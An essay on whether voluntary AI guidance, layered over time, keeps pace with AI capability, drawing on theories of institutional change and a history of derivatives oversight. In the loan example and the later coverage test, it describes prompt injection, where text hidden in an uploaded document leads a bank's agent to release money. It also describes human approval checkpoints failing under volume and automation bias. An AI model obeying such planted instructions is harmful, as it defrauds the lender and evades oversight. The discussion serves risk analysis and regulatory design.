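# Whether voluntary AI guidance, added layer by layer, keeps pace with AI capability

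## The claim that voluntary guidance can keep up with AI

Governments that want to influence how companies use artificial intelligence can pass a law or publish guidance. Guidance is quicker to write than a law, which takes years, but courts can't enforce it and companies are free to ignore it. Many governments started with guidance for systems that make predictions, then added guidance for systems that produce text and images, and most recently for systems that take actions. They often kept the earlier documents in place. Defenders of this method claim that it can keep up with AI where legislation can't.

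Voluntary guidance can keep up with AI only if new guidance appears soon after a new capability does and fits the older documents well enough that no risk is left without a rule. Defenders of the claim have mostly argued about the timing.

In 2026, Singapore and the United States responded differently to new kinds of AI. On 22 January, Singapore published voluntary guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with limited human direction. The guidance builds on a general framework from 2020, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). On 17 April, three American bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their fifteen-year-old guidance on the models that banks use in making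 decisions. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Political scientists would call Singapore's approach layering, which means adding new rules while keeping the old ones. The American approach risks drift, in which a rule achieves less over time because circumstances change and nobody updates it.

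### Soft law, hard law and what lies between

Law professor Gary Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines soft law as instruments that set "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". The definition covers professional guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct, as well as Singapore's framework for AI agents. A company in Singapore can disregard the framework without breaking any rule, but it remains legally accountable for what its agents do, as Conventus Law noted in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

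Hard law means statutes and regulations that courts or agencies can enforce. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the best-known example for AI.

A supervisory expectation is a practice that a regulator has told the firms it supervises it will look for, without making it a binding rule. For example, the American bank guidance says a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they kept the power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Under this approach, skipping validation is not in itself grounds for criticism, but regulators can act if it makes a bank's lending unsafe. An examiner judging that would naturally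 consult the guidance.

Supervision is one way voluntary guidance gains force, and Marchant listed several others. A company can refuse to buy from suppliers that aren't certified under a code, and a public body can make certification a condition of a tender. Insurers can make cover depend on a risk management programme. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deception if it publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't. In an injury lawsuit, a claimant can cite the defendant's failure to meet a well-known voluntary standard as evidence that it didn't take reasonable care.

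Most of this list describes what these actors could do. Marchant gave two examples of actors who had done it: some insurers imposed such conditions for nanotechnology, and leading scientific journals refuse stem cell papers whose authors cannot show that they followed the agreed research standards. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, also collected 634 soft law programmes for AI from around the world and scored them against more than 100 criteria. Marchant reported in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme would deliver what it promised. Soft law can therefore have force, but only if someone with leverage enforces it, and for most AI programmes up to 2021 there was no public sign that anyone had.

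### One loan application, three kinds of AI

The guidance distinguishes three classes of AI, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one task through all three. Suppose a customer asks a bank for $20,000 to refit a bakery.

Traditional AI, also called predictive AI, covers systems that predict, score or classify for a defined task. Banks have used it on loans for decades, and the OCC had examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997 until withdrawing it in the 2026 revision. A scoring model takes the customer's income, debts and repayment history and returns a probability of default, which an officer or a fixed cut-off turns into a decision. The probability may be wrong, perhaps because the data came from years of low unemployment, or the bank may misuse a sound one, say by applying a credit card score to business loans. The bank can find evidence of either failure by waiting two years,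 counting the defaults and comparing them with the predictions, a check that the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis. It can also count refusals among different groups of applicants.

Now the bank adds generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content for open-ended uses. A language model reads the bakery's accounts, writes a summary for the loan officer and drafts the letter to the customer. The summary may include a turnover figure that appears nowhere in the accounts, or the refusal letter may give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. A default can reveal a bad credit score, but no later event will reveal these mistakes. The bank also knows less about the tool. Reuel and Undheim (2024) observed in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that the expertise needed to understand these models sits mostly with the companies that build them, which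 have interests of their own. They counted leaks of sensitive training data and impersonation among the immediate risks. Impersonation matters here because the applicant can use the same tools to forge a set of accounts.

Agentic AI covers systems that plan and take actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. The bank's agent writes to the customer for missing papers, queries a credit bureau, runs the scoring model, updates the customer's record and, for loans under some limit, releases the money. Unlike the earlier systems, the agent can act on a mistake itself. It pays out $20,000 on the false turnover figure that an officer might have caught in a summary. Singapore's ministry gave almost the same examples, a changed customer database and a payment, and added a less obvious danger, automation bias, which is people's tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable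 so far. An officer who has approved two hundred of the agent's files without finding an error will probably not read the next one closely. Agents also have a security problem that was much milder in the earlier systems. An agent can treat text hidden in an uploaded document as an instruction, so a dishonest applicant who could once only mislead a reader with a forged paper may now be able to set off a transaction.

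The three classes build on one another. The agent in this example runs on a language model and calls the old scoring model, so it inherits the faults of both. The American guidance of 2026 covers the score but leaves the summary, the letter and the agent to the bank's general risk management.

### The pacing argument

The case for soft law starts from what lawyers call the pacing problem. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Hagemann, Skees and Thierer argued in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018) that software, sensors and networks were worsening the problem in one industry after another, and that informal instruments were gradually replacing traditional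 regulation as a result.

The standard example is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, did not fit the scheme because they have no particular use, so legislators had to add a clause for them partway through. The Act was approved in March 2024, almost three years after it was proposed. Reuel and Undheim regard the timing as lucky, because the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had taken off after it was enacted.

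Speed is only part of Marchant's argument. AI crosses industries and agency boundaries, and some of the worries it raises, such as unemployment, belong to no agency. Governments competing with each other are also reluctant to regulate first. Soft law avoids some of these problems. An agency can adopt or revise it without formal rulemaking, address subjects outside the agency's delegated power, and try several approaches at once. Private standards can apply across borders. In *From Soft Law to Soft Power*, Hagemann made a similar case using Singapore and Japan as examples, but conceded that soft law can leave companies with less legal clarity in the long run and expose agencies to the charge of avoiding proper rulemaking procedure. Hagemann is a policy lead at IBM, and a centre for industry self-regulation helped to pay for the paper. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer rules that nobody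 can enforce against them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Defenders also reasonably argue against comparing soft law with an ideal statute, because that statute may never pass. Marchant recalled that in discussions around 2006, some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

### Easier to issue

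The opposing worry is that this evidence shows only that soft law is easy to issue, which is a much weaker property than keeping up. Even on speed, the record is mixed. The American bank guidance of 2011 was soft law, so the agencies could have revised it at any time, but they left the main text unchanged for fifteen years. South Korea began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007, but Marchant found no posted final version in 2019. The engineering society IEEE started an ethics initiative for autonomous systems in 2016 and planned to finish its fourteen standards by the end of 2021, which is longer than the AI Act took from proposal to approval. The response lag is the time from a capability appearing to guidance on it being issued and taking effect. Soft law removes one cause of a long response lag, formal procedure, but not others, such as a lack of staff, disagreement among the drafters,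 or the fact that no one has to act.

Guidance that is written quickly may still have little effect. Marchant, who favours soft law, calls it a second-best solution and lists its faults. Only responsible companies comply, and some organisations use a code to make it look as though they are dealing with a problem. Much of the language is too general for anyone to measure compliance, and overlapping programmes leave companies unsure which to follow and where the gaps are. To deal with the overlap, Marchant proposed a coordinating committee that would track all the programmes and flag inconsistencies and gaps, so at least one leading defender of soft law saw this problem early.

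Generality seems hard to avoid, even in careful guidance, because drafters do not know where the technology is going. This is probably the central difficulty. Guidance general enough to apply to the next kind of AI may be too general to catch anything in the current kind, while guidance specific enough to be useful will soon need replacing. A fair test of coverage would be whether regulators have named a given risk in a text, whether someone is answerable for it, whether a control could catch it, and whether anyone checks. Publishing guidance quickly helps mainly with naming the risk.

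Reuel and Undheim accept the pacing problem but think soft law is insufficient, and useful mainly as a trial run for binding rules. They want governments to make minimum safety standards mandatory and to build in a way of revising them as knowledge improves. It is unclear whether legislatures can revise standards that quickly, and Reuel and Undheim's own account of the AI Act gives some reason for doubt.

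### How fast capability moved in 2026

Guidance had to keep up with rapid gains in AI capability in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff gave them, with no human stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI noted in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

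METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar evidence at a different company. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even the lowest of these estimates is an acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

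AI use has also spread quickly, which may matter more to a regulator than what the best model can do. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) at organisations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

Not all guidance becomes obsolete at the same rate as agents improve. Singapore's advice to limit which tools and data an agent can reach is as sensible for an agent that succeeds 46% of the time as for one that succeeds 23% of the time. Its advice to define checkpoints at which a human must approve is more vulnerable to progress. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent activity per day, an elevenfold increase, and no one can closely read that much output in a day. Better agents also give their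 supervisors fewer errors to find, which makes automation bias worse. A checkpoint can therefore stop working even though the advice to have one still seems as reasonable as when it was published.

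## How political scientists explain rules that change gradually

Political scientists would say that a checkpoint has drifted if it stops working while the advice behind it stays the same. The term comes from a theory of gradual change that grew out of studies of pensions, wages and parliaments. Most of the rules in those studies were legally binding, and many of the changes took decades. The theory needs some adjustment to fit voluntary guidance, and it seems wrong on one important point.

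### Long calm and sudden breaks

The older account of institutions (the formal and informal rules that structure how people behave) was much better at explaining why they last than why they change. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, notes that people invest in existing rules by building up things such as skills, privileges, knowledge of procedures, and networks with others in the same position. Switching to different rules becomes harder as these accumulate, which scholars call path dependence. In this account, change needs a shock, such as a war or a depression, that loosens the usual constraints and lets politicians choose a new course during a period called a critical juncture. Collier and Collier's 1991 study of Latin America found that the way each country brought organised labour into politics was key to the type of regime that emerged. In a 1999 review of this literature,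 *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, Thelen objected to studying stability and change as separate subjects.

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) begins with the British House of Lords, which fits the older account badly. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the chamber and had several chances to do so. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers at the end of the century. Each step was modest, yet a chamber of landowners became a significant defender of civil liberties.

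In 2001, Eric Schickler described layering in the US Congress, where members added new arrangements on top of old ones without removing them. Thelen used the same idea and added conversion, drawing on the history of German vocational training. German unions opposed the firm-based training system in the late nineteenth century. As workers who had qualified under it filled their ranks, the unions came to want to control the system rather than abolish it.

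Jacob Hacker introduced drift in 2004 to explain American social policy. Programmes that looked stable on paper were protecting people from fewer of the risks they faced, because economic and social conditions had changed. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, wrote that the concept "turned institutional theories of public policy on their heads", since it implied that large changes could happen without any reform. Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen put drift and similar patterns into one list in 2005. They treated an institution as a contest between rule-makers and rule-takers, who are supposed to follow the rules, with each side trying to bend the rules its own way. Mahoney and Thelen kept four of the patterns and tried to explain when each one occurs.

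### Four ways for a rule to change

Displacement means replacing an old rule with a new one. It can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly. Mahoney and Thelen cite markets in China and Cuba, which compete with state-controlled arrangements and may overtake them as more people switch to markets.

Layering adds new rules beside or on top of old ones, which stay in place. For example, a government might add vouchers to a school system without changing anything else. Neighbourhood schools and their local funding remain, but both gradually weaken as families use vouchers to leave. Even small additions can together have a large effect.

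Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. The standard example is the US federal minimum wage, which Congress did not tie to inflation. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and had lost 27.4% of its value by 2022, according to *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023). Hacker, Pierson and Thelen point out in *Drift and conversion* (2015) that anyone who wants a lower minimum wage need only stop Congress from updating it. But drift isn't always deliberate. Galvin and Hacker note in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2020) that policymakers may lack the votes to update a rule or have other priorities.

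Conversion also leaves a rule's text unchanged, but people use the rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising also restrained trade, and used the Act against unions.

### When each mode occurs

Mahoney and Thelen predict which mode will occur by asking whether defenders of the existing rule can block changes to it and whether the people who interpret or enforce the rule have much discretion. The answers give a two-by-two table, which they adapted from Hacker.

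| | Little discretion in interpreting or enforcing the rule | Wide discretion in interpreting or enforcing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders have a strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders have a weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders can protect an old rule but often can't prevent additions. Social Democrats across Europe, for example, stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't keep them from adding voluntary private ones. If the defenders are weak, opponents can replace a strict rule, but they don't need to replace a loose one because they can reinterpret it.

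The drift cell is the least convincing. Mahoney and Thelen have in mind rules that lose their effect because officials stop enforcing them vigorously. Their example is American workplace safety law, which produced very different results under different presidents. That kind of drift does require discretion, but the minimum wage, the usual example of drift, leaves officials almost none. *Litigating Policy Drift* traces drift to rigidity and separates two forms of it. Interval freezing fixes a number, such as a $7.25 minimum wage. Categorical freezing fixes a class of people or activities, such as "employee", while new cases arise that fall outside it.

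Drift seems to arise from either lax enforcement or wording that stays fixed, and the table covers only one of these. The conditions that Hacker and colleagues gave in 2015 account for both better. They hold that drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily someone can block an update. The effects of AI guidance are very sensitive to its surroundings, which makes the other two conditions matter more.

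### Where voluntary guidance falls on the table

Few people can block a change to voluntary guidance, and firms have wide discretion over how to follow it. That puts voluntary guidance in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, which predicts conversion rather than layering. If the table is right, old guidance should stay in force while regulators and firms put it to new uses.

Some conversion does happen, and firms do part of it. A company that adopts an ethics code mainly to look responsible has turned the code into advertising. Binding law can be converted too. France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws in 1981 to strengthen unions in the workplace, but employers exploited ambiguities in them to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions. Mahoney and Thelen call actors like these employers opportunists, meaning that they use whatever openings a rule offers instead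 of campaigning against it.

But regulators have often layered new rules on top of existing ones. Singapore, for example, wrote a separate framework for AI agents when it could have declared that its 2020 framework already applied to them. There are several possible explanations, some more convincing than others.

One explanation for the layering is that different agencies own different texts. A data protection authority can't rewrite a bank supervisor's guidance, so it publishes its own. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's reasoning better than their table. They allow that an actor may have a strong veto over one institution and none over another, and each agency has a veto over its own document. That puts the document in the table's strong-veto row, but firms still have wide discretion, so it falls under drift rather than layering. Their reason for layering still applies, because an agency that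 can protect its own text can't stop another agency from publishing beside it. Separate ownership probably accounts for much of the overlap between agencies, but it is a weaker explanation for Singapore, where both frameworks came from the same part of government. Joint ownership can also produce the opposite of layering. Three American regulators had to agree before they could replace the bank guidance, which may help explain the long delay.

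Another explanation is sunk costs. Firms have written manuals, trained staff and bought software to suit the old guidance, so they might resist losing it. This is path dependence on a small scale, and it should be strongest where firms take guidance most seriously. Banks are the obvious example because supervisors examine them, yet theirs is the guidance that regulators replaced outright. Banks may have seen the old text as a continuing expense and been glad to lose it. One case can't refute the explanation, but this one weakens it more than most would, because sunk costs should have mattered most to banks.

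The simplest explanation is that rules are easy to add. Nobody has to reopen an old agreement, and the agency can show that it has responded. *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) describes an argument by the Canadian scholars Bruce Doern and Seymour Wilson that politicians tend to start with the least coercive response available, perhaps a study or a broad statement of intent, and move to firmer measures only later. Woodside replied that governments sometimes take a hard line from the start, depending on whom the policy targets and how the problem arose. Ease can't be the only reason, though, because reinterpreting an old document takes even less effort than writing a new one.

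What tips the balance, I suspect many regulators would agree, is that firms have to hear about a reinterpretation.

A court publishes a judgment when it reinterprets a statute, but an agency that reinterprets its own voluntary guidance changes nothing for firms until it issues a note, an annex or a new framework, which adds another layer. A document explaining how existing principles apply to AI agents is therefore conversion in substance but layering in form. On this reading, the table is partly right about soft law, though the number of documents makes it look less accurate than it is.

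The theory may not apply to voluntary guidance at all. Streeck and Thelen treated enforcement by a third party as part of what defines an institution, and Mahoney and Thelen assume that people fight over rules because rules distribute resources. People may not bother to fight over a voluntary code that nobody monitors. The theory should work better for guidance that a supervisor, insurer or large customer adopts, because ignoring it then has consequences.

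### Whether the layers fit together

Layering would be harmless if every new document fitted the earlier ones. Howlett and Rayner offer three terms for judging this fit in policy mixes, sets of goals and instruments that operate together. A mix is coherent if its goals can logically coexist, consistent if its instruments reinforce each other in pursuing a goal, and congruent if its goals and instruments work in the same direction.

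For guidance documents, the first two ideas can be combined, with one addition. A set of documents is coherent if those in force share definitions and goals and don't make incompatible recommendations. Definitions matter because they decide which document applies. Suppose that under an older text, an officer at the bank that lends to the bakery must approve every loan before payment, while under a newer one, an agent may release small loans subject to later review. The bank can't follow both. If the definition of "model" includes language models in one text but not in another, the bank may not know whether it has to validate the summary of the bakery's accounts.

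The economist Jan Tinbergen suggested in 1952 that a policy should have roughly as many instruments as goals, though he warned that real policies would nearly always be mixtures. When governments layer guidance by type of technology, they depart from this rule almost by design. An agent that uses a language model and a scoring model falls under all three generations of guidance, and each generation covers accuracy and human oversight.

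Howlett and Rayner call changing a policy mix piece by piece "patching", and designing the whole mix together "packaging". They think patching is more common in practice. The earlier research they review found that deliberately designed mixes also often lacked coherence, consistency and congruence, so replacing everything at once does not guarantee these qualities.

Guidance documents can also be coherent with one another and still leave a large gap. Five documents might use identical definitions and pursue the same goals, yet all fail to mention that an AI agent can follow instructions in a forged invoice. Checking that documents fit together is therefore not enough to tell whether they cover a risk.

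### Are the modes more than metaphors?

"Layering" and "drift" are metaphors, so researchers need observable signs that either has occurred. Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston proposed some in their 2014 article *From Metaphors to Measures*. One is the wording of the rule. *Litigating Policy Drift* reports from their work that policies in "plainer, less malleable language" tend to change through drift. Vague wording gives people room to convert a rule to new purposes, whereas a precisely worded rule tends to stay the same while circumstances change.

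Drift is the hardest mode to observe because the evidence is an update that didn't happen. Waddan and colleagues say the concept "sets a high bar for empirical scholarship". A researcher has to show that circumstances changed, that the rule's effects changed with them, and that an update would have made a difference. The last claim is a counterfactual, and Galvin and Hacker admit that such claims are often complex and open to challenge.

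They nonetheless reply that political scientists can now detect drift and have a fairly good understanding of when to expect it, which is when political polarisation is high, there are many veto points and provisions for automatic updating are weak. Hacker has an interest in the success of his own concept, but the reply is convincing for frozen numbers such as the $7.25 US federal minimum wage, because anyone can calculate what that amount buys. It is less convincing for frozen categories, where a researcher has to judge whether a new case belongs to the old class, and most AI guidance freezes categories.

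One mode of change can also lead to another. Galvin and Hacker studied American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that drift led people to seek workarounds. When the old rule stayed stuck in place, groups that lost out pursued new policies in other venues, which created problems of their own. Drift in one text can thus produce layering around it, so the labels "drift" and "layering" are safer for a particular text over a particular period than for a whole country.

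### Do institutions resist more than the theory allows?

Capoccia worries instead that if people on the ground can always reinterpret or evade rules, the rules seem malleable, and it becomes unclear why anyone should study them as causes. He identifies two features that help institutions resist such change.

The first is consistent categories. When many connected laws sort people or activities in the same way, the public gets used to the sorting, and judges and officials risk their reputations by departing from it. Capoccia's main illustration is West Germany after 1949, where the constitution, statutes and court decisions all distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order", across rules on parties, free assembly and public employment. Controversy over the political vetting of civil servants peaked in the 1970s, but the rules continued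 to operate in much the same way. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh measured this kind of consistency by scoring countries from 0 to 9 according to how many policy areas, from censuses to marriage law, used ethnic categories.

The other feature is control over timing. Officials who decide when reform comes up for discussion can wait until public interest fades and the coalition for change falls apart.

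Mahoney and Thelen could reasonably reply that their table already makes change depend on features of the institution and its setting. They also insist that stability takes work, because supporters have to keep mobilising to defend a rule. Capoccia presents his argument as a complement to theirs, and accepts that entrenched categories can give way, as rules on women's suffrage did. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. His account is still useful for AI guidance, where the agency that wrote a text usually decides when to reopen it and can therefore keep it unchanged by doing nothing, without needing a veto.

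Capoccia's argument about categories implies a drawback to coherence. If every document uses the same definitions, firms and officials will build their procedures around them, and the definitions will be harder to change when a new kind of AI doesn't fit. Coherent guidance may therefore be easier to follow at first but slower to update later. Capoccia studied much weightier categories, so the effect may be small for voluntary texts, but it is a reason not to treat coherence as the only goal.

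### Four questions about a risk

Many of the theory's examples are rules that formally remained in place but stopped serving their purpose. They failed at different points, and each point of failure suggests a question about AI guidance.

First, it matters whether a text names the risk. American unemployment benefits go to employees, not independent contractors, who by some surveys make up as much as 15% of workers. So as gig work has grown, the benefits have covered a smaller share of workers, even though the rules haven't changed. A new risk can likewise fall outside a category that hasn't been updated.

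The second question is whether anyone is responsible for dealing with the problem a text names. This is often contested. In October 2022 the US Department of Labor proposed reclassifying more contractors as employees. *Litigating Policy Drift* reports that efforts to change the classification rules met lawsuits and lobbying from organisations that would have become responsible for the workers' benefits.

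The third question is whether any control could catch the problem. Kenya introduced land documents to secure property rights, and fraudsters exploited people's trust in them by selling fakes. The system still existed, and buyers who asked for documents still received some, but the documents no longer protected them. Mahoney and Thelen observe that rules rest on unwritten assumptions, and a control can fail when one of those assumptions stops being true. Human approval of an agent's work rests on the assumption that a person has time to read it.

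Finally, a rule's effect depends on whether anyone checks for violations. The agency that enforces America's Fair Labor Standards Act has as many investigators as it had in 1948 but six times the caseload. Although the law defines the offence and makes the employer answerable for it, a violation is much less likely to be discovered than it was then.

These four questions make up the coverage test. An applicant might, for example, hide an instruction in a document to get the bank's agent to release $20,000. Guidance fully covers this risk if it names manipulation through outside documents, makes a particular person or firm answerable, and calls for a control that could stop the payment, such as denying the agent access to funds after it has read an unverified file. Somebody must also check the control, perhaps an auditor who plants a doctored file. A general instruction to "manage security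 risks" would count only in part on the first question, because a reader could follow it conscientiously and never think of this risk.

The test applies to the whole set of layers because any document in force can supply an answer. It measures what the guidance recommends, not whether firms follow it. Repeating the test later is a practical way to detect drift, which has occurred if an answer changes from yes to no while the text stays the same.

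### Two response lags

Coverage describes the guidance in place at one moment, but the claim that soft law keeps up is also about speed. The response lag is the time from when a risk or capability appears to when guidance on it is published, plus the time until that guidance takes effect. Separating the two matters because soft law's advantage lies mostly in the first. After publication, firms still have to read the new framework, assign someone to it and change what they do.

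Both lags depend on the dates chosen. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model pursue a goal through repeated steps, came out in March 2023, and Singapore published its guidance on agents almost three years later. Measured from August 2025, when hardly any of OpenAI's users at outside organisations were using its coding agent, the lag was about five months. The earlier date is fairer for judging when a regulator could have known, and the later one for judging when many people were exposed. A comparison between countries should use the same starting date for all of them, and preferably be run with both dates.

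The end of the second lag is harder to determine because voluntary guidance, unlike a statute, has no date on which it starts to apply. The only evidence is signs of use, such as a contract that requires the guidance, an examiner who asks about it or an audit against it. Without any such sign, the lag continues, however long ago the guidance was published. It also continues for any capability the guidance expressly excludes. American bank regulators revised their guidance in April 2026 but excluded agentic AI, so the lag for agents continued.

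## Voluntary oversight in finance since 1995

American regulators left a fast-growing product outside their rules long before they did the same with AI agents. In January 1993, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, exempted most swaps from the requirement to trade on a regulated exchange. A swap is an agreement to exchange payments over a period, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one. Swaps are a type of derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an exchange rate. Derivatives that parties negotiate privately are called "over the counter" derivatives.

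For the next fifteen years, the United States relied on voluntary arrangements to oversee part of this market and the investment banks active in it. Both arrangements had failed by the end of 2008. A voluntary code for currency trading, which began in 2017, has done better so far, though it hasn't faced a comparable crisis.

### Six dealers offer to report on themselves

In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged Congress to require federal oversight of all major over-the-counter derivatives dealers. Banks already had federal supervisors, but five securities firms and three insurers ran their derivatives business through largely unregulated affiliates. Capital rules encouraged this. A registered broker-dealer had to deduct the payments it was owed on interest rate swaps from its net worth, in effect a 100% capital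 requirement, while an unregistered affiliate had no capital requirement.

Most major dealers objected to calls for federal regulation of derivatives, according to American Banker's *GAO's calls for federal regulation of derivatives are unfounded*. In March 1995, six securities firms published an alternative, the Framework for Voluntary Oversight. The six, CS First Boston, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers, had formed the Derivatives Policy Group at the prompting of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the firms were "clearly hoping to forestall action in Congress".

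GAO's follow-up report, also titled *Financial Derivatives* (1996), described how the framework worked. The firms adopted common management controls and sent the SEC and the CFTC quarterly figures on their affiliates' revenues, trading volumes and twenty largest credit exposures. They estimated the loss they expected to exceed only one week in a hundred, which regulators could compare with their capital. They also agreed to give less expert customers a written statement of the main risks. All six firms except CS First Boston, whose affiliate the Bank of England already regulated, reported to the agencies. By August 1996 those five had sent every report they had promised.

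The framework gave regulators information but no new powers. GAO found that neither agency could routinely examine the affiliates, order changes or set capital requirements for them. The framework also had no provision for a firm that stopped complying. A 1996 rule from American bank regulators required banks to hold at least three times their average estimated trading loss in capital, but the six firms rejected any such multiplier. Outside auditors reviewed the firms' models without giving an opinion, since there was no accepted standard to judge them by. The firms' reports left out the names of their counterparties, and a CFTC official warned that this could make the reports less useful in a crisis. On the coverage test, the framework named the main risks and made the firms answerable for them, but nobody with authority checked how they managed them.

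The group's voluntary action still reduced the pressure on Congress to act. GAO eventually closed its 1994 recommendation as not implemented, noting that there had been no market catastrophe and that this action had "replaced the urgency for congressional action".

### An exemption the market outgrew

The conditions the CFTC had attached to its 1993 exemption fitted the swaps of the time. Both parties had to be institutions or wealthy individuals, and each one's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal. They couldn't standardise the main terms or trade on a marketplace where many members could accept one another's offers, a kind of marketplace that didn't exist for swaps in 1993.

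Five years later, the CFTC thought the market had changed. Its concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), cited an industry survey that put outstanding interest rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, 154% more than at the end of 1994. Some swaps had become highly standardised, and firms were proposing central systems for trading and clearing them. Pension funds and school districts had suffered from derivatives losses. The release proposed no rule but asked 75 questions, including whether dealers should register or hold a minimum amount of capital, and how well self-regulation was working.

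Government officials as well as the industry opposed the release. On the day the CFTC announced it, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt expressed grave concern in a joint statement. They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared that the release would create legal uncertainty. Their argument was serious because the CFTC had exempted swaps without deciding whether they were futures, as GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* pointed out, and futures traded off an exchange could be unenforceable. A hint that swaps were futures might have led losing parties to try to escape their contracts. The CFTC had tried to prevent this by stating that all its exemptions remained in force.

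CFTC commissioner Barbara Holum dissented. She accepted that the exemptions needed review but thought the release strayed into areas of regulation that might not suit this market. The Securities Industry Association, a trade group, also disagreed with the CFTC in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998). The Treasury sent Congress a draft law to restrain the agency. In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), CFTC chair Brooksley Born told senators that the draft law would stop the CFTC from acting in market emergencies.

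Congress sided with the Treasury, and in October 1998 it barred the CFTC from issuing new swap rules until the following March. Only weeks earlier, the Federal Reserve had organised a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed in December 2000, excluded most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforces. It also barred the SEC from regulating swaps, except to police fraud and similar abuses.

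Drift therefore explains only the first part of this case, from 1993 to 2000, when the exemption stayed the same while the market outgrew its conditions. The Act was a deliberate change that removed much of the pressure to update those conditions, and closing the gap would now take another act of Congress.

The over-the-counter derivatives market kept growing. Its face value rose from $47.5 trillion in March 1995, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), to $683.7 trillion in June 2008, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008). That is more than a fourteenfold increase, although the two surveys didn't cover the same set of dealers. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, because it is only the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. The cost of replacing every contract at market prices is a better measure,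 and it rose about ninefold over the same period, from $2.2 trillion to roughly $20 trillion. In the next six months it jumped to $33.9 trillion as prices moved, while face value fell for the first time since BIS began its regular series in 1998, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008* (2009).

Credit default swaps were the biggest gap in the voluntary reporting framework. The buyer of one pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a particular borrower defaults. GAO's 1996 account of the framework lists the products dealers agreed to report as interest rate, currency, equity and commodity swaps, options and some currency forwards. It doesn't list credit default swaps. BIS published no regular figures for them until the end of 2004. *OTC derivatives market activity rose in second half of 2007* (Langton, 2008) reported that their face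 value was $58 trillion three years later.

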